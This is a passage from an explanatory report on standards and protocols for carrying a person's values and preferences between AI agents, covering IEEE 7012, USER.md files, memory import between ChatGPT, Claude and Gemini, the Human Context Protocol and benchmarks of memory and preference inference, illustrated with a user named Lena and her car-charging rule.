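| Service only | Service only | Analytics | Service only |
| Analytics | Service only | Analytics | Service only |
| Either | Service only | Analytics | Analytics |
| Service only | Analytics | – | Lena must accept analytics to continue |

The third result is odd because when Lena says she would accept either agreement, her agent signs the one that gives the site more data, even though the site would have accepted less. Her list shows which agreements are acceptable but not which she prefers. Adding a ranking would fix this, as long as the matching rules used it.

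The last result is a bigger problem for the idea of people setting their own terms, because a site that requires analytics can still refuse Lena access, much as it can under an ordinary privacy policy.

Curtis's draft offers three levels of proof: a ticked box, a cryptographic signature, and a signature with a record that an outside auditor can check. At every level, Lena has to trust the site to do what it agreed to. The draft requires the site's signature only if the agreement lists the site's identifier, while in IEEE's description, both sides sign. A record with only Lena's signature would be weaker evidence in a dispute.

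According to InfoQ's *MyTerms*, accepting an IEEE 7012 agreement creates a binding contract, which gives sites a stronger reason to keep it than they had to keep a P3P policy. They still need a reason to accept one. InfoQ describes a hypothetical scenario from Dan Leninger of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that could provide it. A shopper looking for an appliance would give a recommendation service her privacy terms, and it would show her only the shops that had accepted them. Shops that refused could lose sales, just as advertisers that ignored P3P lost cookies. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* proposes training, certification and an industry white paper to encourage real-world adoption of the standard.

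### Preferences about content and cars

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on preferences that apply to content rather than people. Someone who publishes a web page could attach this to it:

> train-ai=n, search=y

A website could use the vocabulary in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) to ask AI developers not to train generative models on a page, but let search engines list it. If a category is missing, the preference counts as unknown, so a program can distinguish no stated preference from a refusal. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. Recipients are free to decide whether to comply.

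Even two categories have been hard to agree on. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version defined the training category around large "foundation models", but in the August 2026 version it covers any model used to generate synthetic content. The later version also carries a warning that its contents don't yet reflect a consensus.

MPAI, a standards body for AI-based data coding, has written JSON schemas for passengers in self-driving cars. MPAI's preferences schema has fields for language, seat and mirror positions, display, driving style, routes, and sources of information and entertainment. A passenger could carry these settings from one hire car to the next. A simplified entry might be:

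> language: English; driving style: gentle

A car can easily switch to English, but each manufacturer could interpret "gentle" differently. A separate MPAI profile schema includes special needs such as "LimitedVision" and "LowUnderstanding". Unlike the request for captions in ISO/IEC 24751, these entries describe impairments without specifying how the car should help.

### Why some standards hold

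One explanation for this history is that a standard succeeds when its vocabulary is small, the required action is clear and someone has a reason to comply. The older cases and the IETF's draft only partly fit this explanation.

| Standard | Small vocabulary? | Clear action? | Reason to comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P, full policies | No | Left to the browser | Weak | Uncommon beyond popular sites |
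| P3P, cookie summaries | No | Yes, block or allow | Strong for advertisers | Widely used, but often evaded |
| GUMO | No | No | Weak | Used in research |
| ISO/IEC 24751, learners' profiles | Fairly | Yes | Weak | Limited use |
| Solid, permissions | Yes | Yes | Weak for developers | Limited use |
| IETF, AI preferences | Yes | Yes, if the recipient complies | Depends on the law and the recipient | Unfinished |

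P3P provides the best evidence about what drives adoption because its full policies and cookie summaries shared most of their vocabulary. Companies adopted the summaries when a browser acted on them and ignoring them had serious consequences. Solid and ISO/IEC 24751 suggest that giving software a clear action to take isn't enough if ignoring the standard has no such consequences.

The evidence that a small vocabulary encourages adoption is weaker. Advertisers adopted P3P despite its long lists, and the IETF's two categories are still in dispute. A short list may improve accuracy more than adoption, since site owners using P3P often confused similar terms. Companies may also comply only with what somebody checks. Internet Explorer checked whether a cookie had an acceptable P3P summary but not whether the summary was true, so companies had a reason to supply one even if it was false.

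This explanation was still fitted to a few cases after the event. P3P's full policies and GUMO each lacked more than one of the three conditions, so it's hard to tell which mattered most for them. Solid also had practical problems, such as hosting, that the explanation doesn't cover.

### What this means for values and personality

A standard for values or personality shouldn't need a large vocabulary. The refined Schwartz theory has 19 values and the Big Five has five traits, while P3P's four main lists contain 40 terms. Agreeing on which list to use could be harder, but the bigger obstacle is that a score doesn't require any particular action. If Lena sent a tariff site her score of +0.67 for care for nature, the site could show her green tariffs first, mention them at the bottom of the page or do nothing, and she couldn't prove that it had ignored her score. An agreement not to share her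 data with third parties would give her a specific rule to enforce.

None of the standards described here has fields for a person's values, and only GUMO, which remained a research vocabulary, covers personality. Even preferences still lack a shared format. In its report, Stanford HAI describes the memory features in current AI products as incompatible and calls for common schemas for preferences, goals and constraints that also record where each entry came from, how certain it is and how long it remains valid.

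Lena could avoid sending her values to most services. Her agent could turn them into specific requests, such as a 60 per cent charge by seven or no sharing with third parties, and send only those. The charger or site would then have clear instructions, and Lena could check whether it had followed them.

A common format for values would be more useful when Lena changes agents. The new agent would have a reason to read her scores, because she is its customer and would otherwise have to answer 57 questions again. The format could require the fields needed to interpret the scores, such as the questionnaire's version and the scoring rule, and a program can reject any file that lacks them. The format couldn't specify how the agent should act on the scores.

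## Profile files and protocols for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents already use profiles without a common format. A language model can read ordinary prose, so the simplest profile is a text file that software adds to the model's input at the start of each session.

### A text file about the user

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, uses a file called USER.md. OpenClaw's *USER template* starts with fields for the person's name, what to call them, their pronouns, their time zone and general notes. An open section follows, with questions about what they care about, what they are working on, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. The template includes an instruction for the agent to update the file over time, so the agent may write most of the entries. Lena can also edit the file herself.

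The program loads USER.md and a second file, MEMORY.md, which can hold project details that don't affect how the agent should behave. USER.md has its own small space limit in the model's input. If Lena edits USER.md during a long session, the agent picks up the change on a later turn. If USER.md doesn't exist, the session starts without it.

OpenClaw recommends writing each entry as an instruction that begins with a word such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". A line above the instruction gives the date on which the agent observed the preference and marks it as active or superseded. Lena's charging rule might look like this:

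> observed: 2026-09-20; status: active
>
> Always have the car at 60 per cent or more by seven in the morning.

If she lowers the figure to 50, the agent should mark this entry as superseded and put the new one next to it. The rule exists because systems tested on the HorizonBench benchmark often went back to a user's original preference after the user had changed it. The entries are written as direct instructions because models tested on another benchmark, PrefEval, followed preferences much less reliably in long conversations. Both choices are sensible responses to known failures, but the documentation doesn't report a test of whether they work.

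Instructions suit preferences better than values. "Lena cares about security" doesn't tell an agent to do anything, and rewriting it as "Always choose the safer option" would create a rule she never set. The recommended format also has no place for her reason, so the agent can't tell that the 60 per cent is meant to let her reach her family. The date shows only when the agent observed a preference, so Lena's own rule looks the same as the agent's guess.

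The file has no access rules for individual entries either. The agent reads the whole file in every session, so even when Lena is booking a plumber, the model's input includes a line about her sister's pregnancy. The documentation warns against building a "dossier" and recommends storing only details that improve the agent's help, but the agent has to judge which details those are.

Text files are easy to read, copy and keep. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a year of using such files with agents and praises them for these qualities. Its author stored the files in Git, a tool that records every change and moves files between computers. But they weren't easily available on the author's phone, and agents running on other machines couldn't reach them.

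### Memory in the main assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep users' profiles on company servers, which makes them accessible from a phone but harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. The older version of the feature keeps a list of separate memories, while the newer one continually updates a summary. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that the newer version can revise memories as time passes. That should help with an entry such as "Lena's sister is pregnant", which will eventually stop being true.

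Lena can correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out some details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often but keeps the original. To remove a saved memory completely, she has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copy, such as one in a file or a connected email.

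A stored preference may also have no effect. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for how well ChatGPT followed preferences: 55.3 per cent in 2025 and 71.3 per cent in 2026. That is a large improvement, but an outside test would be stronger evidence, and even the better score is well below what Lena needs from a charging rule.

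### Moving from one assistant to another

Suppose Lena wants to move from ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes three steps:

1. She copies a prompt that Anthropic has written and pastes it into ChatGPT.
2. ChatGPT writes out what it remembers about her.
3. She pastes the result into Claude, which picks out the key information and stores it as separate entries.

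The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned from past conversations, with dates if available and in Lena's own words where possible. It doesn't ask ChatGPT to separate what she stated from what it inferred. If ChatGPT has concluded that she "cares more about price than about carbon", Claude can receive that guess with nothing to distinguish it from her 60 per cent rule. She can edit the text before pasting it, but only if she notices the problem.

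Claude may then discard Lena's charging rule, the entry she needs most, because Anthropic says Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. She might have to add the rule again by hand. Anthropic also describes the import as experimental. To move back, she can ask Claude to write out its memories word for word and save them as a text file. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls the move simple for people who know where to look, but the warnings about lost entries make the title too optimistic.

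Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways to bring data into Gemini. The first is almost the same exchange of pasted text. The second is to upload a ZIP file of up to 5 GB containing the person's chat history, which ChatGPT and Claude both let users download. Google's *ICYMI* (2026), from November, still advertises both methods. Android Authority reported in March that Gemini didn't connect directly to other assistants, so users had to transfer the data themselves.

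A full chat history keeps the original wording, so Gemini could identify Lena's family as her reason for choosing 60 per cent. But it also gives Google everything else she told ChatGPT, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. Gemini also has to infer her preferences again, and Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) found that models extract unreliable details from real conversations. Neither route transfers a record with fixed fields.

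It is less clear what ChatGPT can import. TechRadar's *Hit your Claude limit?* reports that all three assistants have built-in import tools, but OpenAI's memory guide doesn't describe one. Lena could still paste a description of herself into a chat and ask ChatGPT to remember it.

Other companies have built converters for individual conversations, because assistants store conversations in different formats. Tom's Guide's *I moved my ChatGPT context to Claude* tested one called SkillSync. Claude continued a project from about 20 ChatGPT messages and followed the instructions in them, but uploaded files didn't transfer. SkillSync is useful for finishing a piece of work in another assistant, but it doesn't give Lena a profile that she can check and reuse.

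### The right to data portability

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they provided to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The company has to send the data directly to the other company only where this is technically feasible.

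European data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include data that a company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not what the company infers from it. Lena could therefore request the chat in which she set her charging rule, but probably not ChatGPT's conclusion about price and carbon. A memory summary can mix provided and inferred data in a single sentence, which makes it hard to say how much of the summary the right covers.

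A machine-readable file may also be of little use outside the product that exported it. Anthropic lets people export their Claude data, but they can't import the file into another personal Claude account. If a company's own product can't load the file, a competitor's is unlikely to restore the whole profile from it. According to Stanford HAI, the GDPR and California's privacy law point towards profiles that people control, but the technology to make the rights in these laws meaningful doesn't yet exist at scale.

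Portability rights don't require companies to offer convenient import tools. In April 2026, Google excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from its Gemini import feature. A user in the UK could have downloaded their ChatGPT history but not used this feature to load it into Gemini.

A decision of 16 July under the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services, including access to information across apps (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*). Google has appealed. If the decision stands, a new assistant could read Lena's calendar and emails as Google's own services can and build its own profile of her, but it would not receive the profile her old assistant had built.

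### The Human Context Protocol

Copying a profile between companies leaves Lena with several versions to correct. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping one set of preferences under her control and letting each assistant consult it. The paper's Human Context Protocol (HCP) stores preferences in natural language, limits what each program can read, and lets her withdraw access later.

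Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes an HCP server that sits between an assistant and whatever software stores the memories. This could be a simple conversation history or a database that searches by meaning. The protocol covers only the messages between them, so an assistant doesn't need to know how the storage works. The server provides three operations:

- Schema definition lets the assistant find out how the preferences are organised.
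- Preference search finds the ones it needs.
- Preference update changes them.

If Lena's agent is choosing a tariff, it might first use schema definition to learn that the server has a home energy category, then search that category and find "I want at least 60 per cent by seven so that I can reach my family." If she tells the agent that her sister has moved in next door, it can send an update, and any other assistant with access will find the new version. If each assistant had its own copy of her profile, she would have to correct each one separately.

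A user can share only part of a profile. Lena could let a tariff site search her energy preferences but not her notes about her family. But the sentence about charging combines the figure the site needs with a reason it doesn't, so the server would have to remove the reason or store the two parts separately.

Withdrawing access stops future searches, but it can't remove what a site has already copied. Her IEEE 7012 terms could forbid the site by contract to keep a copy, and ProjectVRM's *Protocols for MyTerms* (2025) suggests that HCP could store a reference to those terms with her preferences.

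*Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, an early version of the proposal by Shah, South and colleagues, argues for replacing guesses from behaviour with preferences that people state directly. This would avoid mistaking Lena's old six o'clock charging for a wish, but it gives her more work. Stanford HAI warns that systems don't scale if they depend on people deliberately entering information. It would also let software observe preferences, with permission, as long as the software labels its inferences. That seems more practical, though it brings back the errors that stated preferences were meant to avoid.

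### Why a company would support it

Shah and colleagues expect HCP to increase competition by making it easier for people to switch assistants. But easier switching works against the provider Lena already uses. If ChatGPT knows a year's worth of her habits and Claude knows nothing about her, she has a reason to stay with ChatGPT even if she prefers Claude. Stanford HAI accepts that the companies best placed to build rich profiles gain the most from keeping them to themselves. *Position*, a 2026 version of the HCP proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats adoption and market incentives as counterarguments to answer.

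The existing tools partly fit this account. An import tool helps a company win customers from its rivals, and Anthropic and Google have both built one. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises an import that takes less than a minute. But Anthropic also explains how to take memories out of Claude, so companies don't always resist export. Exporting text that a person has to copy, paste and check is a fairly small concession. HCP would require much more, because an assistant would have to keep using a profile that its competitors could also read.

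A small assistant has little stored memory to lose, so it might adopt HCP first. This would help Lena only if the assistant she already uses also let her export her preferences. A large customer, such as a school system, could require this export when it buys an assistant for thousands of people. Stanford HAI recommends trials in education, health and employment services, which could create such customers. It regards open standards and federal privacy law as prerequisites.

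HCP has a working prototype, and Loyal Agents, a joint initiative of Stanford and Consumer Reports, lists an open-source demonstration. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Personal Portable Memory* describes another project built on the protocol. These projects show that the protocol can be implemented, but not that companies will adopt it or that an assistant serves people better with access to an HCP profile.

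### The architecture and the missing standards

Stanford HAI's report came out of a March 2026 workshop that brought together Stanford, the Gates Foundation, Amazon Web Services and the Mozilla Foundation. The report sets out a fuller design in five parts.

| Part | What it does | Example for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Keeps readable entries with their date, source, category and confidence | Holds her charging rule and questionnaire scores |
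| Policy and authorisation service | Checks which categories a program may read | Allows the tariff site to read about energy |
| Context router | Selects the relevant entries and removes other details | Sends the 60 per cent rule without her reason |
| Audit and provenance log | Records every reading and change, without overwriting old records | Shows that the site read the rule on Tuesday |
| Shared interface | Lets programs add, search, update and delete entries | Lets a new agent use the same store |

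Routing is the hardest part because permission and relevance are separate questions. The tariff site may have permission to read all of Lena's energy preferences, but it doesn't need her charging times to quote for heating. The router has to decide what is relevant to each request, and it may need a language model to do so. Stanford HAI notes that most current memory systems send such work to models on outside servers. A system meant to limit disclosure could therefore disclose the whole profile to whoever runs the model. The report proposes running small models on people's own devices and asking permission before passing anything sensitive to a larger one.

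The report lists four standards that portable memory would need at a minimum. The first is the common schema mentioned earlier, which would also have to separate what the person declared from what a model inferred. The second is a set of commands for reading, changing and versioning entries. The third is a permission model that people can limit, withdraw and audit. The last is an export format that preserves the meaning of entries instead of dumping raw logs.

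Pasted memories fall short on most of these. They may include dates, but they have no standard field for certainty, no expiry and no permissions. They also mix declared entries with inferred ones. A chat-history ZIP is close to the raw log that the report proposes to replace.

The participants also left open whether a single permission should cover a subject, a purpose, a type of organisation or one session. For Lena, permission for "energy" is easy to understand but might let a charging company see which evenings she is away. Asking her permission for each session would reveal less but interrupt her every night. The participants did not settle how a withdrawal should reach every connected tool that already has the data.

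### Smaller proposals

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, provides part of the groundwork. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) notes that MCP servers for memory already exist, but no standard defines which tools, fields and permissions they should offer. Lena's assistants could therefore connect to the same server but expect different tools, fields or permissions.

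Several small projects have tried to fill this gap. UPP standardises the commands for handling information about users. VCP's *Open protocol specification* defines a signed token that contains a person's context and that a program can check for tampering. USRCP stores structured facts, such as the user's time zone, and leaves less precise memories to other software.

| Proposal | Main contents | How a program gets them | Evidence of use |
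|---|---|---|---|
| USER.md | Dated instructions, each active or superseded | Reads the whole file | Part of one agent program |
| HCP | Preferences in natural language | Searches a server | Prototype and demonstration |
| UPP | Events and definitions of labels | Sends commands such as "retrieve" | Published specification |
| VCP | Preferences, constraints and personal states that fade | Reads a signed token | Its developers' own code packages |
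| USRCP | Structured facts and encrypted free-form facts | Searches for exact keywords | Published design |

The memory guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mention none of these five. A code package shows that a developer has built something, which is much weaker evidence than a second company choosing to use it.

The designs would also treat Lena's information differently. In VCP, a state such as "in a hurry" can lose strength over time, much like GUMO's default lifetimes. That would be wrong for the battery rule, since a requirement for 60 per cent shouldn't gradually drop to 40. USRCP's exact search would find an entry labelled "charging" if an agent used that word, but could miss it if the agent searched for "car battery". A search by meaning would be more likely to find the entry, but might also return others the agent didn't need.

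### A sample record

None of these designs has a standard entry for a values score. The following invented JSON record combines Lena's personal security score with her charging rule.

```json
{
  "person": "Lena",
  "schema": "sample-profile-1",
  "entries": [
    {
      "type": "value",
      "name": "personal security",
      "centred_score": 1.33,
      "overall_mean": 4.0,
      "instrument": "PVQ-RR, 57 items, English",
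      "scoring": "mean of 3 items minus mean of all 57",
      "source": "declared: questionnaire answers",
      "recorded": "2026-09-14",
      "may_read": ["home agent"],
      "expires": "2028-09-14"
    },
    {
      "type": "preference",
      "name": "morning charge",
      "battery_percent": 60,
      "by": "07:00",
      "reason": "I want to be able to reach my family.",
      "source": "declared: typed by Lena",
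      "recorded": "2026-09-20",
      "may_read": ["home agent", "car charger"],
      "expires": "2027-03-20"
    }
  ]
}
```

The score counts as declared because Lena gave every answer and a fixed formula calculated the score from them. Her charger can read the rule but not the score, which it doesn't need. The rule expires after six months because her car, her job or her sister's address could change. Both lifetimes are illustrative, and evidence about how quickly such entries go out of date might support different ones.

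A program can check that the record has every required field, that 60 is a number and that each date has the right form. It can also compare fields to catch mistakes that checking each field separately would miss. In Stanford HAI's invented example of a child's vaccination record, the last flu dose is dated 12 October 2026, but the record was last updated in February of that year.

### One record, two programs

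Even when these checks pass, two programs may act on the record differently. Suppose Lena's car is at 15 per cent at midnight and gains ten percentage points an hour while charging. Two competing home agents have permission to see her whole record, and both read it without error.

The first treats 60 per cent as a target. It interprets her high security score as a wish for predictable bills, so it waits for the cheapest hours, starts charging at half past two and stops at seven with the battery at 60 per cent. The second treats 60 per cent as a minimum and interprets the score as a wish to be ready for an emergency, so it starts charging at midnight and reaches 85 per cent by seven.

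| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts charging | 02:30 | 00:00 |
| Battery at 03:00 | 20% | 45% |
| Battery at 07:00 | 60% | 85% |
| Obeys the charging rule? | Yes | Yes |

If Lena's sister rings at three, the first agent may have left Lena without enough charge to get there. If nobody rings, the second has bought 25 percentage points of charge that Lena didn't ask for. Both agents use the same syntax, the rules for how the fields are written, but they interpret "security" and even "60" differently.

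Better definitions would settle part of this. The schema could rename the field "minimum_battery_percent" and add another for the maximum. It could specify that "07:00" means local time, since an agent that assumed Universal Time would finish an hour late during British Summer Time. It should also define what happens on the expiry date. One agent might delete the rule and let the battery run down, while another might keep following the rule and ask Lena to renew it. The schema could require the second behaviour, which is safer.

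Developers could check these definitions by giving different agents the same record and the same simulated night, then comparing what they do. The workshop's example of a portable school profile needs a similar test. A pupil called Alice has a score of 0.92 for linear equations, which a new learning program maps to its own curriculum. The program should treat the score differently depending on whether it is the share of questions she answered correctly, which depends on how hard they were, or an estimated probability that she has mastered the topic.

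The security score is harder to fix in this way because, like Lena's score for nature, it doesn't require any particular action. UPP counts a system as compatible if it implements the required commands and data structures, regardless of how it works internally. That makes adoption easier, but it also means that both of Lena's agents could be fully compatible even though they interpret the score differently. Adding her reason in natural language, "to reach my family", supports the second agent's interpretation, but a model still has to connect it to a call at three in the morning.

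A profile could include a few decisions Lena has already made, so that a new agent can test its interpretation before it takes over charging the car. For example, she might have decided to pay more to keep the battery above 30 per cent all night in the week the baby is due. If an agent reads her record and still plans to start charging at half past two, it has misunderstood her, and it can ask her about the decision before she needs the car.

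## Inferring a profile from conversations

Few people will type out their values and preferences, let alone a set of test decisions, so many assistants build a profile from what their users say in passing. Suppose Lena mentions to her agent that her pregnant sister is staying, and a little later writes, "It's freezing. Turn the heating up tonight, I don't care what it costs." The next day her profile has a new entry, "values comfort over cost", and in spring the agent passes over a cheaper tariff because of it.

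### From one remark to a value

Software turns a conversation into a profile entry in roughly five steps. It selects passages, extracts candidate facts, generalises them to preferences or values, merges the result with older entries, and stores it with the supporting evidence. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system from Huawei, covers all five steps.

In one of its two modes, the Huawei system splits a conversation into episodes when the topic changes. Lena's sister and the heating are different topics, so the split could separate Lena's request from the reason for it. Yun and colleagues had a model map the topics in people's chats by reading four messages at a time, with an overlap of one. A reason given five messages earlier would never have appeared in the same group as the request. The other Huawei mode also shows the model earlier messages and related memories, which it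 can use to interpret a request but not as evidence for a new entry.

The model then writes down candidate facts. From Lena's message, it should extract that she asked for more heat on one night and said the cost didn't matter. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) starts with a JSON profile of empty categories, such as age, interests, preferences and personality traits, which a model fills in as the person talks. None of the listed categories is for temporary circumstances, so the model would probably put Lena's request under preferences and could easily drop the word "tonight".

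Generalising is the riskiest step. Lena may like a warm house, may have been worried about her sister, or may have been exaggerating. "Values comfort over cost" fits the remark no better than the other explanations, but it affects far more decisions. The Huawei system can derive broad properties such as appetite for risk from several memories, which is safer than relying on one.

The system can add a new entry, use it to reinforce or update an existing one, combine the two, or skip it. Suppose Lena's profile says "compares energy prices carefully". The software might wrongly conclude that she has changed her mind and mark this entry as expired. If she later jokes about that night's heating bill, it might count the same night twice. *MindMemOS* keeps successive versions on a timeline, so a mistaken update can at least be reversed. It also sorts a user's corrections by whether they apply to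 the current task, to a type of situation, or long term. Lena's request belongs in one of the first two groups, but a model does the sorting and can still put it in the wrong one.

Finally, the software should store the entry's provenance, including a link to the original message with its time and speaker. A better entry would be:

> asked for extra heating whatever the cost; one occasion; sister staying; source: Lena's message, 21:40

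This would justify asking her the next time her family stays, but not choosing a more expensive tariff.

Huawei reports that its system achieved 94.0 per cent accuracy on LOCOMO, which mainly tests recall of facts and events from long conversations, and 70.6 per cent on PersonaMem, which tests whether a system keeps track of a person's changing characteristics. The gap suggests that remembering what somebody said is easier than understanding them, though the tests also differ in other ways and the results are Huawei's own.

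### Lost and invented memories

Memory systems often miss even facts that people state outright. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write life stories for 20 simulated users and turn these stories into about 30,000 rounds of conversation with an assistant. It also listed 14,948 facts that a memory system should store, including jobs, health, relationships and tastes. After each conversation, the researchers compared this list with what the system had stored to tell whether an error came from extracting a fact, updating it or using it in an answer.

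Some of the assistant's messages contained false statements about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor corrected. A good system should ignore these statements. The table shows results for four of the six systems.

| System | Facts found | False statements ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
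| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

MemOS found the most facts, but it also stored more than half of the assistant's false statements. Memobase ignored four in five of the false statements but found only about one fact in seven. If Lena's agent says that she "likes a warm house" and she doesn't object, a system that stores nearly everything may record the agent's guess as a fact about her.

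Most failed updates were omissions. Often the system had never stored the old fact, so it had nothing to replace. Some systems also performed worse when the history included irrelevant conversation. When Chen and colleagues added enough unrelated material to make each user's history about six times as long, the share of facts that Mem0 found fell from 42.9 to 3.2 per cent.

Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so an independent test of the ranking would be useful. The simulated users also talked about themselves more tidily than most people do. But the benchmark mostly covers plain facts, such as a person's current job title, so many of these errors arise before the software tries to infer the person's values.

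### Preferences that depend on the situation

Software that remembers everything correctly can still apply a preference in the wrong situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can work out which preference applies to a new request. Each of the 756 test cases contains a new request and eight earlier conversations, in which a simulated user hints at a preference by criticising the assistant's drafts until one satisfies it. For example, one simulated user is a researcher who wants an article to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, but to embrace computational methods when writing with Dr Park.

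To score an answer, the researchers split both the true preference and the model's guess into separate requirements. Precision is the share of the guessed requirements that are right, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the model found. Suppose Lena has three requirements for when family stay: the house should be warm, the cost doesn't matter, and she should get a message about the bill the next day. A model guesses four requirements, of which two match her first two and two are wrong. Its precision is 50 per cent (two of four) and its recall is 67 per cent (two of three).

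The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about that well, with a precision of 49.1 per cent and a recall of 64.6 per cent. When the researchers gave it only the earlier conversations in which the same preference applied, precision rose to 69.6 per cent and recall to 84.5 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing the relevant conversations. In a sample of 50 poor answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, 86 per cent used a preference from the wrong context. An agent that heats Lena's house at any cost when she is alone would make the same mistake.

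The models also did better when the relevant conversations were the most recent, which suggests that they gave those more weight. This helps when someone has changed their mind, but it could also let one unusual conversation last week outweigh two years of consistent ones. Summarising each conversation first improved the weakest model's combined score for precision and recall by 13 points, but did little for the strongest models.

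Models were much better at following a preference than at inferring it. When Kim and colleagues stated the true preference, GPT-4o rated nine of the ten models above 8.6 out of 10 for satisfying it. When those nine had to infer the preference, they scored between 4.9 and 7.7.

All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but developers should still test for the same types of error.

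### The value or the surface feature?

Even the right conversations may support more than one explanation of a person's choices. Suppose Lena has chosen between two energy suppliers 20 times and always picked the greener one, which also wrote to her more formally. Now the greener supplier sends chatty messages and the dirtier one writes formally. A model that has learned that she values greener energy should predict that she will pick the greener supplier, while one that has learned to go by formal tone should predict the dirtier one.

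*Deep Value Benchmark* showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between descriptions of AI agents. Each description combined a deep value, such as not harming others, with a surface feature, such as formal language. In these choices, the option with the user's preferred value always had the user's preferred feature too. The models then had to predict which option the user would choose when one had the preferred value and the other had the preferred feature.

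The models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time on average, whereas guessing would score 50. The nine models ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models could match values accurately when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so the main difficulty seems to have been identifying the value behind the earlier choices.

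The earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, so the models can't be said to have been wrong 70 per cent of the time. *Deep Value Benchmark* describes this as a worst case, because a real history would usually contain a few choices that separated the two explanations. In a separate check, people who were told a user's value predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't give people the main test, so we don't know whether people would also have relied on the surface features. The newest models tested were from April 2025.

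On the cold night, Lena's agent made the opposite mistake and inferred a broad value where a narrow explanation would have been enough. The difference may arise because the benchmark required models to predict a choice, whereas software that fills in a profile often prompts a model to name a value or trait, and the model will usually supply one. In both cases there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. An agent can get better evidence by looking for a choice that would distinguish them, such as whether Lena turns the heating up on an equally cold night when nobody is staying.

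### Predicting 57 answers from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues tested inference on real people, using their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting. They also answered the 57-item PVQ-RR. A model then used each person's chats to predict all 57 answers and explain its predictions.

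The model matched people's answers exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared scores for whole values instead of single answers, the rank correlation was about 0.58, which they call moderate.

The share within one point is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess on a six-point scale comes that close 33 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the true answer. Always guessing the group's most common answer could do better still, without using any information about the individual. The researchers therefore also calculated a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) that penalises large errors more than small ones.

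| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction of action | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Personal security | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Care for nature | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, the model came within one point three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was almost zero. Most participants and the model probably both rated this value highly, which would produce close agreement without showing how participants differed. The kappas for Lena's three values are between 0.26 and 0.32, so a similar prediction for her would be weak evidence. The percentages also imply 63 answers for each value, but 20 people could have given at most 60, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

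The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, though the paper doesn't say by how much. Yun and colleagues suspect the bias comes from the model's training data. The topics of the chats may also have contributed. Only 6.3 per cent of those the software extracted concerned culture, so many participants may never have mentioned the traditions they cared about.

Several errors came from treating a topic's absence from the conversations as a sign that it was unimportant to the person. One man rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because the subject had never come up. Other errors came from reading too much into one remark. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model predicted that he cared little about it, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

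The model's confidence did not reliably indicate its errors either. The model was 95 per cent confident that never being shamed was very important to one woman, because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She had rated that item 3 out of 6 and explained that she didn't much care what others thought. If a profile stored the model's confidence as the certainty of the entry, this error would look like one of the profile's best-supported facts.

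### Convincing people is a different test

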